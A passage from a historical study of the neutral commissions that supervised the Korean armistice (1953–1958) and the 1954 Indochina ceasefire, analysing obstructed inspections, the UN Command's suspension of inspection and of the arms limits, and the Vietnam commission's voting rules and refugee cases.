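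The secret minutes of 19 October strengthen the suspicion. The Czechoslovak delegate complained that the Northern side had had more than 46 hours to prepare. It could have emptied the airfield, he said, leaving only "the bombed-out planes" and a few people to escort the inspectors. Since it had not done so, he and his colleagues were in a difficult position in the NNSC. An inspector was thus explaining to the inspected side how it should have hidden its aircraft. Bi thanked him and asked for more criticism of this kind. (The delegate also spoke of twenty days in which to prepare, which does not fit a request made on the 12th unless the Northern side had earlier warning.)

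The allies guarded these consultations closely. A Czechoslovak lieutenant-colonel named Vajda, who seems to have taken part in both the planning and the inspection, later attempted suicide after bad news about his fiancée and received emergency treatment at an American medical facility. According to a Czechoslovak report of 1 December, the Chinese were so afraid he would talk that they recommended moving him even if it killed him, or silencing him "by other means".

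The Swiss were slow to draw conclusions from Uiju. At the end of October their delegation's diplomatic adviser, Walter Bossi, compared the NNSC to a well-oiled cart that should keep running properly. Petitpierre said in his November speech that no particular difficulties seemed to have arisen. But by January 1954 the head of the delegation, Friedrich Rihner, had concluded in his final report that the means of inspection were too weak for the NNSC to contribute much to peace.

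### A complaint against the UN Command

The NNSC's first internal conflict arose from a Northern complaint. On 24 August 1953 the Northern side asked for a mobile team to visit three prisoner-of-war camps in South Korea, where it said the UN Command had obstructed a North Korean Red Cross delegation. The NNSC sent officers from all four countries. They could not agree on the findings, and the Military Armistice Commission received no joint report.

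Unlike the failure at Uiju, this one shows no sign of a dispute over whether the team should go. The outcome for the complainant was still the same, because the Northern side had no finding to support its accusation against its enemy.

### The northern case for unequal inspection

The aim at Uiju was to hide aircraft, but the secret minutes also record an argument for limiting inspection in general. By early 1954 the Swedes and Swiss were pressing for the same inspection methods in both halves of Korea, and on 15 February the Chinese and North Korean officers explained why they could not accept this.

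They said that the South was importing consumer goods, and that the Americans were happy to show the papers because they wanted to advertise their aid. The North, they said, was importing industrial equipment from the Soviet Union and its allies. In their account, its new factories were directly related to national defence, so the speed and scale of construction were state secrets. They added that the Americans could allow wider inspection in the South because it was an American colony, while North Korea was a sovereign state.

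The point about factories has some merit, though the remark about a colony is propaganda. The armistice did not restrict machine tools, and an inspector who read every freight document at Manpo would have learned a good deal about North Korean industry that the Northern side had never agreed to reveal. The armistice protected secret weapon designs but not freight documents. However, the argument does not apply to Uiju, where the inspectors wanted the records of an air base, or to the four blocked requests about prisoners.

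The Polish delegate said in the discussion that the Czechoslovak and Polish inspectors had been too eager in the South and had set precedents that the other side could now invoke in the North. The Swiss government's 1955 report, which Smetánka quotes, supports his account. The Czechoslovaks and Poles had asked for inspection in the South that went somewhat beyond the armistice, and the Swedes and Swiss had agreed for the sake of thoroughness. When the Swedes and Swiss asked for comparable conditions in the North, the Czechoslovaks and Poles "adamantly opposed" every request.

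On 1 March the allies were still talking about turning the NNSC into "a fighting instrument against the enemy". On 15 April, Sweden and Switzerland warned that they would have to reconsider their participation. A week later the Chinese officer told the delegates not to obstruct inspections or limit spot checks. It is doubtful how much this instruction changed at the ports of entry, because Zala and colleagues write that North Korea had allowed no investigations there since February.

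In August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called the generals to Beijing. He wanted the NNSC to survive, or at least wanted the Americans to take the blame if it did not. He told the Czechoslovaks and Poles to improve their relations with the Swedes and Swiss, whose life in the North he thought boring, and to keep the NNSC busy so that nobody could call it useless. In September all four delegations signed their first joint report on the rotation of troops and the exchange of material.

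Czech writers disagree about whether the Swedes and Swiss served the UN Command in the same way. Alex Švamberk has argued that they stood up for the Americans much as the Czechoslovaks and Poles did for the Northern side. Smetánka thinks the secret minutes refute this. Švamberk is partly right. Zala and colleagues write that the Czechoslovaks' and Poles' coordinated tactics drove the Swiss to side constantly with Sweden to keep the balance, and that Rihner could not always be truly neutral. The Swiss also moved easily among senior Americans, and Bossi wrote home with some pride about the generals he had met. But voting with a like-minded colleague is very different from taking instructions twice a week from the army under inspection, and none of this evidence shows the Swedes or Swiss doing anything like that.

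### Restrictions in the South

According to a Swedish armed forces history cited by Jonsson, the southern side reported "quickly and probably fairly". But from April 1954 it restricted inspectors much as the North did. They could no longer see original documents, and they had to apply before inspecting a rotation of personnel. Mueller-Lhotska considered that the NNSC had now lost its active and independent role in the South too.

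The timing suggests retaliation, since the Swedes and Swiss had just failed to obtain equal inspection methods in the North, but Jonsson attributes it to mutual distrust. The South Korean government had never regarded the NNSC as neutral, and the Americans suspected its Czechoslovak and Polish members of spying. The UN Command was now withholding the same kind of evidence as its opponent. The September report looked like progress, but it rested on figures that the inspectors could no longer check properly in either half of the country.

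### What did most to defeat the inspectors

Grafström blamed the design of the inspection system, writing that the NNSC could not prevent either side from moving combat material in or out. He wrote that effective control would have needed "at least one hundred or so inspection sites", but the armistice provided five on each side. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, refers to strong evidence that North Korea brought in aircraft through places that were not ports of entry.

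The shortage of posts explains how aircraft could arrive unseen, but it doesn't explain why inspection failed at Manpo. The team there was in the right place and watched trains go by, but it learned only what North Korea had already told it. A hundred posts under the same conditions would have helped by making smuggling less convenient, but they would mostly have produced more figures that matched the announcements. The inspectors would still have depended on those announcements.

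The negotiators had meant the mobile teams to cover the rest of the country. Only four of the ten were used in 1953, and the NNSC later accepted a Swiss proposal to cut them to six. Here the commission's membership seriously weakened the inspections, because the two members who followed the Northern side's line could keep a team at Panmunjom, or help that side prepare before they let one go. A fifth member with a deciding vote would probably have sent more teams north. But the base commander at Uiju could have refused him the flight log as easily as he refused the Swiss, and in the NNRC a majority had not been enough to bring unwilling prisoners out of their compounds.

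Control over access therefore seems to have been the main reason the inspections failed. Until April 1954 the same four countries, also working at five ports, could examine original documents in the South and check large movements of men and arms. The comparison is imperfect because all four members wanted thorough inspection in the South and only two wanted it in the North. Manpo is better evidence, because the fixed team there needed no vote to begin inspecting but still had no way to get the documents when the North Koreans refused.

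## How inspection and the arms limits in Korea ended, 1955–1958

By the spring of 1954 both sides were restricting the inspectors. South Korea wanted them out of the country, and the United States increasingly agreed. The UN Command stopped inspection in the South in June 1956 but promised to keep the limits on weapons. It abandoned those limits a year later.

### Pressure from Seoul

South Korea, which had not signed the armistice, argued from 1954 that the inspection system had failed and the North was rearming. It wanted the Czechoslovak and Polish officers out of its ports. According to a speech recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 792nd Meeting* (1955), South Korea's Provost Marshal General wrote to the Czechoslovak and Polish members in November 1954, warning them to leave peacefully within a week. Jonsson describes a similar warning around the New Year from the chief of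 police, who added that nobody could guarantee their safety.

Demonstrations against the NNSC followed. South Korea's representative at the United Nations credited President Syngman Rhee with restraining the violence, while the Polish delegate said the police had organised the demonstrators. An American official later told allied diplomats that the United States had persuaded the South Korean government to halt the protests. This suggests that the government could control them, whoever had started them.

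### Why Sweden and Switzerland stayed

Sweden and Switzerland also wanted to end their work on the NNSC. In April 1954, General Paul Mohn of Sweden argued for abolishing the commission, and in December Sweden's UN ambassador said publicly that the country might have to reconsider its participation. Switzerland had expected a short mission, but by the end of 1954 it had spent nearly five million francs and was struggling to find officers who could leave their jobs for six months.

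But neither country would simply withdraw. According to Zala and colleagues, the Swiss government felt it could not leave on its own initiative because the United States and South Korea wanted the NNSC dissolved. Leaving would have looked like a favor to the United States when Switzerland was trying to convince the communist states that it was independent. In March 1955 Lindt, the Swiss observer at the United Nations, wrote that Washington was again trying to make the two countries take the blame for a one-sided dissolution. He thought it had become much more dangerous politically to give up the mandate than to continue it.

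Sweden and Switzerland tried to shrink the NNSC by agreement. In April 1955 Sweden proposed, with Swiss support, abolishing all ten fixed teams and keeping only an office to analyse the belligerents' reports. Poland and Czechoslovakia insisted that any reduction stay within the terms of the armistice. Late that summer the fixed teams were cut from five to three on each side. In October the Swedes and Swiss proposed moving the remaining six to the Demilitarised Zone. The Northern side offered in January 1956 to keep one team on each side, which would visit the other two ports when needed. The Swedes and Swiss were ready to accept.

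### Washington considers acting alone

In January 1955, General John Hull, the UN commander, recommended dissolving the NNSC and rescinding the limits on reinforcement in paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d), by unilateral declaration if necessary. Washington's reply, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955), said that the Defense Department fully supported him but the State Department did not. State argued that the United States had made the armistice as agent of the United Nations, after consulting the fifteen other governments with troops in the war, and could respond to northern violations only by consulting them again. It preferred a gradual approach, beginning with a proposal to hand the NNSC's work to the Military Armistice Commission.

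The telegram also asked Hull for a fully documented case on northern violations that Washington could publish. Sixteen days later, on 21 February, the UN Command asked the NNSC to send three teams to airfields in six areas of the North, perhaps to get the missing evidence. According to the American account in the United Nations debate, the Czechoslovak and Polish members stalled for a week, during which UN radar showed most of the MiG fighters leaving. The Swiss and Swedish inspectors on one team reported that they could get within fifteen metres of only three of the MiGs. The Northern side also would not let them see the records of aircraft movements or the airfields' surroundings, and they could not reach a convincing judgement.

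The Polish delegate told the same committee that the teams had found that the ten aircraft on the airfield were not new arrivals. The teams cannot all have agreed on this if their Swiss and Swedish members had been unable to judge. His criticism of inspection in the South was fairer. The UN Command now carried inspectors over airfields there in blacked-out helicopters, for their protection. He said that looking out of a door from several hundred feet up was much worse than being kept fifteen metres away on the ground.

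The Americans had better evidence of their own. They said photographs taken on the day of the armistice showed that no airfield in North Korea was working, and within a few months radar was detecting more and more jets flying from northern bases. If the photographs were accurate, many of those jets had probably arrived after the armistice. But this intelligence came from a belligerent, and no neutral inspector had confirmed it.

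By August 1955 some State Department officials were close to Hull's position on the inspectors. Sebald's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* set out a plan for the UN Command to announce the end of the NNSC's activities in the South and eject the Czechs and Poles, by force if necessary. The UN Command instead settled that month for the cut to three teams.

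### The suspension of 31 May 1956

The United States lost patience when the Swedes and Swiss prepared to accept one inspection team on each side. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records Robert Murphy, the deputy under secretary of state, explaining the new plan to the allies. He did not expect the Northern side to begin using its ports of entry as the armistice required. The UN Command, he said, would have to close all but one of its own ports, leaving its supply lines vulnerable to air attack, or face constant demands to inspect the others. Under the plan, the Swedes and Swiss would have a final choice to leave voluntarily or to leave when the UN Command escorted the Czechs and Poles to the Demilitarised Zone.

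Several allies were uneasy. Belgium opposed any unilateral action that seemed to depart from the armistice, and the Netherlands wanted some kind of control to continue. Canada and France feared the effect on Indochina, where a similar commission was supervising another imperfect ceasefire. When the Belgian diplomat asked whether the UN Command would now be free to do as it pleased, Murphy answered that the Command meant to deal only with the inspection teams. South Korea's representative stayed behind to say that moving the teams was not enough and that the NNSC should be dissolved. Sebald told him that the allies would never accept more.

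On 31 May, General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior member, announced in the Military Armistice Commission that the UN Command would "provisionally suspend" the provisions governing the NNSC's work in its territory for as long as the other side remained in default. The Command expected the teams to leave in about a week. Paragraph 13(d), which limited weapons, would stay in force. Gard's words are in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956).

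Gard cited as evidence of default that the Northern side had submitted 162 reports on combat material, against 1,969 from the UN Command over the same period. (Jonsson dates the period from the armistice's entry into force, which he puts in June 1955, almost two years too late.) The totals are weak evidence by themselves, because an army that replaces more equipment has more to report. Gard's remark that the northern reports still omitted all aircraft was more damaging, since inspectors had seen MiGs on northern airfields and the dispute was about when the MiGs had arrived.

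The Northern side protested the ultimatum but said it would agree to withdraw the fixed teams temporarily to Panmunjom, because it wanted the NNSC to survive. Both sides could therefore accept the teams' departure, but they still disagreed about whether inspectors could ever return. On 5 June the NNSC agreed unanimously to withdraw its teams provisionally, adding that this did not change the commission's legal status. The Military Armistice Commission could not agree on a response.

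On 8 June Gard told the NNSC that the suspension would take effect the next day. According to Jonsson, the NNSC's secretariat had four hours to act. The four delegations met between midnight and one in the morning and recalled every team from both the North and the South. The order went out over the Swiss camp's only telephone line, and by 12 June all the inspectors were back at Panmunjom. The Swiss delegation had already shrunk from 96 men to 14.

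### Whether one side could suspend the armistice

Paragraph 61 of the armistice requires both sides' commanders to agree to any amendment. Under paragraph 62, every provision stays in effect until an agreed amendment or a political settlement expressly supersedes it. Jonsson concludes that the suspension violated both.

The United States replied that the UN Command had amended nothing. In its report to the United Nations, quoted in a U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, the Unified Command called the suspension a "remedial step" by "one party to a contract" that the other party had failed to honour. Murphy had told the allies much the same.

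The argument had some force. The Northern side had withheld documents that inspectors needed, and a party can stop carrying out its obligations under an agreement without claiming to have changed the terms. But only the UN Command had found a breach serious enough to justify the step. The armistice left such findings to the Military Armistice Commission, where the accused side could block them, and paragraph 62 did not let a side release itself from the terms, even if its grievance was genuine.

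### Two weapons

The Defense Department wanted to modernise American forces in Korea, but paragraph 13(d) allowed only replacements of the same type and effectiveness. In 1955 the State Department was willing to read the paragraph liberally, so that new equipment could replace obsolete equipment, and in November it drafted an order to that effect. Sebald (1955), in *Disagreement with Defense on Action with Respect to Paragraph 13 d*, reported that the services had cleared the draft with minor changes. Then an admiral refused to agree unless the order included the 280 mm gun and the Honest John, an artillery rocket, both of which could fire nuclear as well as conventional warheads.

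The two departments were still arguing about these weapons a year later. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, November 28, 1956* (1956) records its legal adviser, Herman Phleger, telling Defense's lawyers that bringing the weapons in would violate paragraph 13(d) under even the most liberal reading. He said Northern breaches entitled the United States to terminate or suspend the agreement, but then the other side would no longer be bound either. According to a Defense lawyer's note of the same meeting, Phleger raised no legal objection and called the matter purely one of policy. State's much longer version gives his reasons, but it also records him saying that the armistice should not stand in the way of a necessary decision, which may be mainly what the Defense lawyer heard.

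The U.S. State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, January 18, 1957* (1957) describes the Defense Department's explanation of its motives. The United States was spending about $1.25 billion a year in Korea, and Defense hoped that modern weapons would eventually allow a smaller South Korean army. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that northern violations had upset the military balance. Everyone present believed the violations had occurred, but they agreed that their evidence was not in a form that would convince the Swiss, the Swedes or the allies. Defense agreed to assemble a better case.

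Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had reviewed the evidence of violations by 4 April, when the National Security Council discussed Korea. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 318th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he had no doubt that the violations were very large, but he said the evidence did not prove this. He saw no sign of nuclear-capable weapons in the North and doubted that Moscow would entrust them to China or North Korea. Most of the evidence also dated from before August 1956, when the United States had told the United Nations it sought no change in the armistice beyond removing the inspection teams. Dulles thought this made it hard to use the old violations to justify another change.

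President Eisenhower asked whether the United States had ever deliberately broken an international agreement. He broadly sided with Dulles, and the council put off a decision until the departments had consulted selected allies.

The plan went ahead within three months. Minutes of 13 June, published by the National Security Archive, show Dulles still hoping to avoid "such monster weapons" as the two that Defense wanted. Jonsson's statement that Dulles announced on 14 May that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea therefore overstates how firmly Dulles had decided. South Korea's defence minister nevertheless took the matter as settled. In a letter of 15 May, quoted in another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, he expressed "extreme pleasure" at the decision to send nuclear-capable weapons.

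On 21 June 1957 General Litzenberg, then the UN Command's senior member, told the Military Armistice Commission that his side no longer considered itself bound by the limits in paragraph 13(d). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, his condition for restoring them was that the military balance return and the Northern side show by its actions that it was willing to comply. He did not say who would judge when this had happened. His northern counterpart accused the United States of turning South Korea into a base for atomic warfare. In January 1958 the United States deployed Honest John rockets, 280 mm guns and nuclear warheads there.

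### Northern rearmament or American plans

The UN Command justified both decisions by citing North Korean rearmament that inspectors could not document. The historian Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, argues that even the 1956 suspension was meant to prepare the way for nuclear-capable weapons.

Kim is probably right about the Defense Department, which had backed Hull's proposal to end inspection and the arms limits together. But the State Department kept the limits out of the 1956 decision and assured the allies that they would stand. Murphy's complaints to the allies about one-sided inspection, South Korean hostility and the burden on the ports are enough to explain why the teams were removed. Their removal also did not clear the way for new weapons. In April 1957, when Eisenhower wondered whether anyone would notice the guns arriving, Radford pointed out that the UN Command still had to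 report each item.

The American belief that the North was rearming does not explain why the United States chose in 1957 to respond with nuclear-capable weapons. The belief was sincere, since officials also stated it in secret meetings, where they had no public to persuade. But *American Nuclear Weapons in South Korea*, published in The National Interest, quotes Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, who wrote that there had been "no showing" that northern strength required such weapons. The United States had also helped create the imbalance by withdrawing six of its eight divisions since the armistice, and the Defense Department wanted modern weapons partly so that South Korea could cut its army as well.

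Paragraph 13(d) was also less of an obstacle to ordinary modernisation than the UN Command's declaration implied. By January 1957 the State Department had approved everything on the Defense Department's list except the Honest John and the 280 mm gun, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. In April Dulles told the council that the United States could bring in everything but those two by interpreting the paragraph, without breaching it. Radford disagreed, saying the wording was so strict that any new weapon would cause as much trouble as those two. This may be why Dulles was willing in June to give notice while still hoping to keep the two weapons out.

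The army had no such hope. Six days after Litzenberg's announcement, Secretary of the Army Brucker wrote that modernising its forces in Korea without the two weapons was "an illusion" (*Memorandum From the Secretary of the Army (Brucker)*, 1957). Northern violations gave the UN Command its legal argument, but the wish for these weapons best explains why it gave up the paragraph when it did.

### The split in the NNSC

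The NNSC took no position on the declaration because its four members could not agree on how to respond. Czechoslovakia and Poland wanted it to condemn the declaration as a violation of the armistice and a threat to peace. Sweden and Switzerland replied that a neutral body with a mandate from both belligerents could act only if its members agreed, and that the matter was outside its mandate anyway.

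The armistice supports the Swedish and Swiss reading, since it did not give the NNSC the job of deciding whether violations had occurred. But the two countries had judged compliance before. In May 1954 they rejected a Polish report that accused the UN Command of building up its forces, and told the Military Armistice Commission in a memorandum that the Command had loyally kept to the letter and spirit of the agreement. That case differed in that the memorandum concerned figures they had inspected, but they still made the judgement without the other two members.

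The Swiss and Swedes also had a political reason to stay silent. Looking back in February 1959, Swiss Foreign Minister Petitpierre said that leaving the NNSC at that time would have let communist propagandists cite Switzerland and Sweden as chief witnesses to a breach of the armistice by the UN side. Signing a condemnation would have made the two countries witnesses even more directly.

The dispute also affected the NNSC's routine evaluations. On 29 June 1957 the UN Command said it would send no more reports on combat material. Sweden and Switzerland then wanted the NNSC to evaluate only reports on personnel, but Czechoslovakia and Poland objected. In the autumn the NNSC sent separate reports on personnel and combat material for June, but its evaluations for July onward covered only personnel. The Czechoslovak and Polish members eventually signed the evaluations for August to October. All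 four delegations stayed at Panmunjom, and North Korea expelled two of them in the 1990s.

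## The commission in Vietnam from 1954 to 1961

The Geneva Conference began its talks on Indochina on 8 May 1954, the day after the communist-led Viet Minh captured the French fortress at Dien Bien Phu. By then the NNSC was deadlocked over inspection in North Korea, and the delegates disagreed about whether to copy it. Zhou (1954) reported in *Telegram, Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong and Others, Regarding the Situation* that he had insisted on using the Korean commission as the model. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a commission of India, Pakistan, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

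According to the U.S. State Department's *Fifth Plenary Session on Indochina, Geneva, June 8, 3:03 p.m.* (1954), Walter Bedell Smith, the American delegate, objected that Poland and Czechoslovakia had used a veto to frustrate the NNSC and that Molotov wanted "arrangements exactly like those in Korea". Smith wanted impartial members and thought India and Pakistan might be among them, while Molotov wanted states that each side could trust. In the department's *Twelfth Restricted Session on Indochina, Geneva, June 4, 3 p.m.* (1954), Molotov called it essential to include countries that had diplomatic and political relations with each side.

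The French-backed State of Vietnam also rejected Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to a U.S. State Department (1954) telegram, its delegate said that staying out of a war was not enough to make a state neutral, which was the test the Korean armistice had used. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, suggested Ceylon, Burma, India, Indonesia and Pakistan, whose prime ministers had recently met at Colombo. He later offered to let each side add one state, but Molotov refused.

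On 12 June Molotov told Eden that he could accept majority decisions on some questions if each side had half the seats. He suggested that the conference decide which questions needed a majority and which needed unanimity. The U.S. State Department's *Smith–Eden Meeting, Geneva, June 12, Morning* (1954) records Eden's reply that there was no real difference between majority and unanimity in an evenly divided commission. In a commission of four, for example, a majority meant three votes, so at least one had to come from each side.

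Two days later Molotov presented a revised plan. Zhou (1954), in *Telegram, Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, Regarding the Thirteenth Restricted Session*, told Beijing that two of the plan's twelve points had changed because "we have made concessions" on deciding by consensus. Molotov again proposed that India take the chair. Smith said the plan contained nothing new, but the French delegation privately told the Chinese that it was interested, especially in an Indian chairman.

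The conference finally accepted a Chinese proposal to appoint India, Canada and Poland. Słowiak (2019), in *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*, writes that the British Foreign Office suspected Krishna Menon, an Indian diplomat close to Prime Minister Nehru, of being behind the proposal. Having three members resolved Eden's objection, because India could form a majority with either of the others. Each side still had a friendly inspector, as Molotov wanted, but no longer had a veto on most questions.

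All three members had a stake in the outcome. India wanted prestige as a neutral power and had its own interests in South-East Asia. Poland began preparing on Soviet orders on 20 July, before the conference had published its results. Canada's High Commissioner in London called the task "certainly ungrateful" but saw no way to refuse it. The Canadian government feared offending the United States, which disliked the settlement, and accepted on 28 July after the Americans had reassured it. Canada and Poland both expected to depend on Indian support, and the Polish government told its delegate not to antagonise the Indians.

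### Votes and reports

The French and Viet Minh commands took responsibility for carrying out the ceasefire and assigned the International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC) to supervise them. Articles 34 to 43 of The World and Japan Database's *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954) set out the commission's rules.

Article 41 let the ICSC adopt recommendations by majority vote, and made the Indian chairman's vote decisive if the votes were divided. Recommendations to amend the agreement had to be unanimous. Article 42 also required unanimity on violations "which might lead to a resumption of hostilities", but named only two kinds: a refusal by a party's forces to make the movements in the regroupment plan, and an armed violation of the other party's zone, territorial waters or air space.

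This rule applied only to a list of violations that did not include illegal arms imports, so India could join Canada in adopting a finding about such imports against Poland's vote, or join Poland against Canada's. Time's *Terms of Surrender* therefore overstated the rule when it described it as a veto for any member over any action on dangerous violations. Even on the listed violations, a lone dissenter could block a decision but could not prevent the matter from being reported. Article 43 then required the ICSC to send the members of the Geneva Conference a majority report and one or more minority reports.

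The ICSC's inspectors had stronger formal powers than those in Korea. When a team disagreed, Article 38 required it to send each member's conclusions to the commission, whereas in Korea separate reports had no official weight. The ICSC could open an investigation on its own initiative. Local authorities had to give its teams the documents they needed and summon witnesses. Under that rule, an inspector at Uiju in Korea would have been entitled to the flight log. Mobile teams could move freely along the frontiers, the coast and the demarcation line, but they needed the local command's agreement to go anywhere else.

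The negotiators left enforcement much weaker. If a party refused a recommendation, or anyone hindered the ICSC's work, Article 43 provided for informing the members of the conference but did not oblige them to act. Zhou had proposed that the nine participants act as a court of appeal for disputes the commission could not settle. On 4 June Eden called this worth studying, and Molotov spoke of the participants agreeing on "collective measures". The final agreement included neither idea.

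In practice the ICSC wrote to Britain and the Soviet Union, the Co-Chairmen of the conference, although the ceasefire agreement does not mention the Co-Chairmen. Eden and Molotov had invited the three members to serve, and the British government's stationery office published the reports. According to Słowiak, the ICSC's only means of pressure was a letter urging the Co-Chairmen to act. But the Co-Chairmen belonged to opposite blocs and had no third member to settle their disagreements. India's vote could produce a finding against one side, but any joint action on it needed the consent of the Co-Chairman from that side's bloc.

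### Separating the armies

The two armies had 300 days to regroup on either side of a demarcation line near the 17th parallel. The agreement gave French forces 80 days to leave the area around Hanoi, 100 to leave Haiduong and 300 to leave the port of Haiphong. The Viet Minh had deadlines of 80, 100, 200 and 300 days for leaving areas in the South. Each army was giving up land that the other wanted, and if one stopped moving, the other could stop too.

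The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* attributes the ICSC's success in overseeing the transfer of power and the French withdrawal in its first year to the parties' agreement on both. This seems right, since withdrawing in stages would have tied the two armies' withdrawals together even without inspectors. The ICSC could settle disputes along the way, but it did not have to persuade either army to leave.

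Article 21 avoided the main quarrel over prisoners in Korea. Within thirty days of the ceasefire in each area, each side had to release all prisoners of war and civilian internees to the other. The receiving side had to help them reach their country of origin, their usual home or the zone of their choice. Because the handover came first, the ICSC only had to supervise the releases, not screen the prisoners as the NNRC had.

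### The movement of civilians

Article 14(d) allowed civilians to move to the other zone until the troop movements were complete, and required the local authorities to permit and assist the move. The negotiators regarded it as a technical clause, and neither side expected more than some tens of thousands of people to use it.

The ICSC counted 892,876 people moving south and 4,269 moving north. South Vietnam's refugee agency recorded 768,672 people arriving on French, American and British ships and aircraft, and the government in Saigon estimated that another 109,000 came by their own means. These figures are inexact because some migrants travelled without registering and others made the journey several times to collect more aid. Słowiak thinks the true number going south may have exceeded a million.

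Many of those who left were Catholics who feared reprisals from the Viet Minh. Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's prime minister, drew much of his support from northern Catholics and, with American help, encouraged them to come. Agents spread rumours that the Americans would bomb the North, and priests told villagers that the Virgin Mary had departed. People also had material reasons to go. Those in the Red River Delta remembered the famine of the 1940s, and the Americans gave refugees $89 each, more than an average Vietnamese earned in a year.

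Northern officials tried to slow the departures by withholding information and travel permits. In early October 1954 nearly 10,000 people who wanted to leave gathered at Phat Diem, and the authorities arrested some of their priests. After an ICSC mobile team intervened, the authorities took 8,268 people by motor boat to the French evacuation zone. Słowiak takes that number from the ICSC's first interim report.

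### What the team saw at Phat Diem

Mobile Team 17 went to Phat Diem on 27 November to find out whether more people wanted to leave and whether officials were issuing permits. The ICSC had already received 104 petitions in its boxes, covering 615 people who had asked to go. On the first day, a crowd with complaints blocked the team's way to the cathedral until the team turned back. The team then toured the district's four communes, one a day, under orders to keep its guards behind it so that people could approach. In three communes, 439 people from 65 families told the team that they wanted to go south, as did 72 nuns, but nobody in the fourth commune did.

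The team reported that the public knew about Article 14(d), that officials cooperated and that the system for issuing permits was satisfactory. The Canadian member attached an appendix that disputed much of this. He pointed out that the team had never seen a recent permit or met anyone who was getting one. He wrote that the guards had stayed behind the team for only a few hours, and that local officials had gone ahead throughout, turning people back. He had recognised one young demonstrator several times in different clothes, once among the officials. One woman had reached the team by wading chest-deep across a canal. He had also seen armed guards push a nun back into a building when she tried to approach.

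The Indian chairman had seen little of this. The Canadian wrote that officials turned people away so quickly and furtively that he usually could not alert the chairman in time. According to Słowiak, Indian chairmen of mobile teams generally intervened only when they personally faced an undeniable violation. This standard was defensible for a neutral, but it rewarded officials for hiding their obstruction from the chairman.

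The Polish delegation blamed local officials for the trouble over permits at Phat Diem, and its deputy representative told Warsaw that this was meant to protect the government in Hanoi. The Poles persuaded the Indian delegation, and the ICSC's final report only mildly reminded the North to do better. The Poles' explanation was partly true, because some local commanders were stopping people against the orders of the Viet Minh leadership.

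The Poles also argued that southern propaganda violated the spirit of the agreement, and that moving was pointless with elections due to reunify the country. The team found some support for the propaganda claim in Phat Diem, where people in one commune said that priests and nuns had pressed them to leave by warning of war and an atomic bomb. Still, Article 14(d) required officials to help anyone who wished to move, whatever their reason.

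Canada had its own reasons to look hard for violations, since the Canadian public cared about Christians under communist rule and the United States wanted violations exposed. Nobody confirmed what the Canadian officer said about the nun. But he also noticed that people who wanted to complain about the clergy reached the team all along its route, while everyone who had trouble reaching it wanted to go south. This pattern is hard to explain by chance, and the Polish report to Warsaw makes his suspicion of the officials more credible.

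### Delays at Ba Lang and Pakha

By the end of 1954, refugees were gathering in the cathedral compound at Ba Lang, and the French asked for an ICSC team before any violence broke out. A northern liaison officer delayed the team until 3 January 1955. Armed guards then kept it in the provincial capital, about 40 kilometres from Ba Lang, until the 8th. Meanwhile, local people angry at the arrest of some fishermen disarmed soldiers and occupied the compound. The army sent in large reinforcements on the 8th and arrested more than 200 people, and the resistance was over by the time the team was free to leave.

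In its report, the team criticised the treatment of the inspectors and the refusal to issue travel permits. The Polish member also got the team to blame the French, on the ground that their ship's presence showed "an unnatural interest" in the area. A majority rule could not prevent compromises like this if the members preferred to sign a joint report.

The French asked the ICSC to protect 4,000 of their former irregular soldiers in the Pakha region from attack by the northern army. The Polish delegation reported to Warsaw that it had raised doubts about facts and articles to drag the matter out, giving "our friends" time to "liquidate the band". The Poles lacked the votes to defeat an inquiry by themselves, but the army needed only a delay.

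Unlike the Czechoslovaks and Poles in Korea, the Polish delegation in Vietnam seems to have had considerable freedom. Słowiak found no evidence that Moscow or Warsaw controlled it day to day, although it consulted regularly with Hanoi's leaders. Sherwood Lett, the first head of the Canadian delegation, wrote in December 1954 that he could predict most Polish moves and was more concerned about the Indians.

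### Arms at the points of entry

As in Korea, the agreement allowed only piece-for-piece replacement of weapons and capped troop rotation, in this case at 15,500 troops a quarter. Troops and replacement weapons had to pass through fourteen points of entry, seven in each zone, where the ICSC stationed its fixed teams. The agreement also prohibited new military bases.

The Government of Canada calls the effort to keep out military equipment and personnel a "complete failure". By its account, both Vietnamese governments imported weapons illegally by keeping inspectors away from the port or airfield when the cargo arrived. The two governments also supplied the boats in which Canadian naval officers patrolled the coast, and the officers rarely saw anything that looked like smuggling. The mobile teams meant to cover the gaps between the fixed posts never worked as intended.

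The fixed teams also required unanimity before any activity, although the agreement contained no such rule. One member could therefore delay an inspection until a ship had unloaded, and the Government of Canada writes that a team often gained access only after a potentially embarrassing incident was over. The negotiators had solved the problem of tied votes in the commission, but its majority could do little with a report from a team that had arrived too late.

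Another weakness was that the commission relied on each side to announce arrivals and departures of troops and arms at least two days ahead, so that inspectors could be present. A government that was smuggling would not announce the cargo. To catch the smuggling, a team had to hear of the shipment some other way, agree to inspect it and get past that government's officials.

American aid reached the South fairly openly, so inspectors could observe violations there. In the North, they could neither observe violations nor establish that there were none. South Vietnam and the United States argued that the North's violations, though unproved, entitled them to do the same. The UN Command made a similar argument when it renounced the Korean limits in 1957.

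### Whether South Vietnam was bound

A French brigadier-general and a Viet Minh vice-minister signed the ceasefire for their commands. Lumen Learning's *The Geneva Agreements* notes that this bypassed the State of Vietnam, which was to govern the South. Diem's government maintained that it was not bound by an agreement it had not signed.

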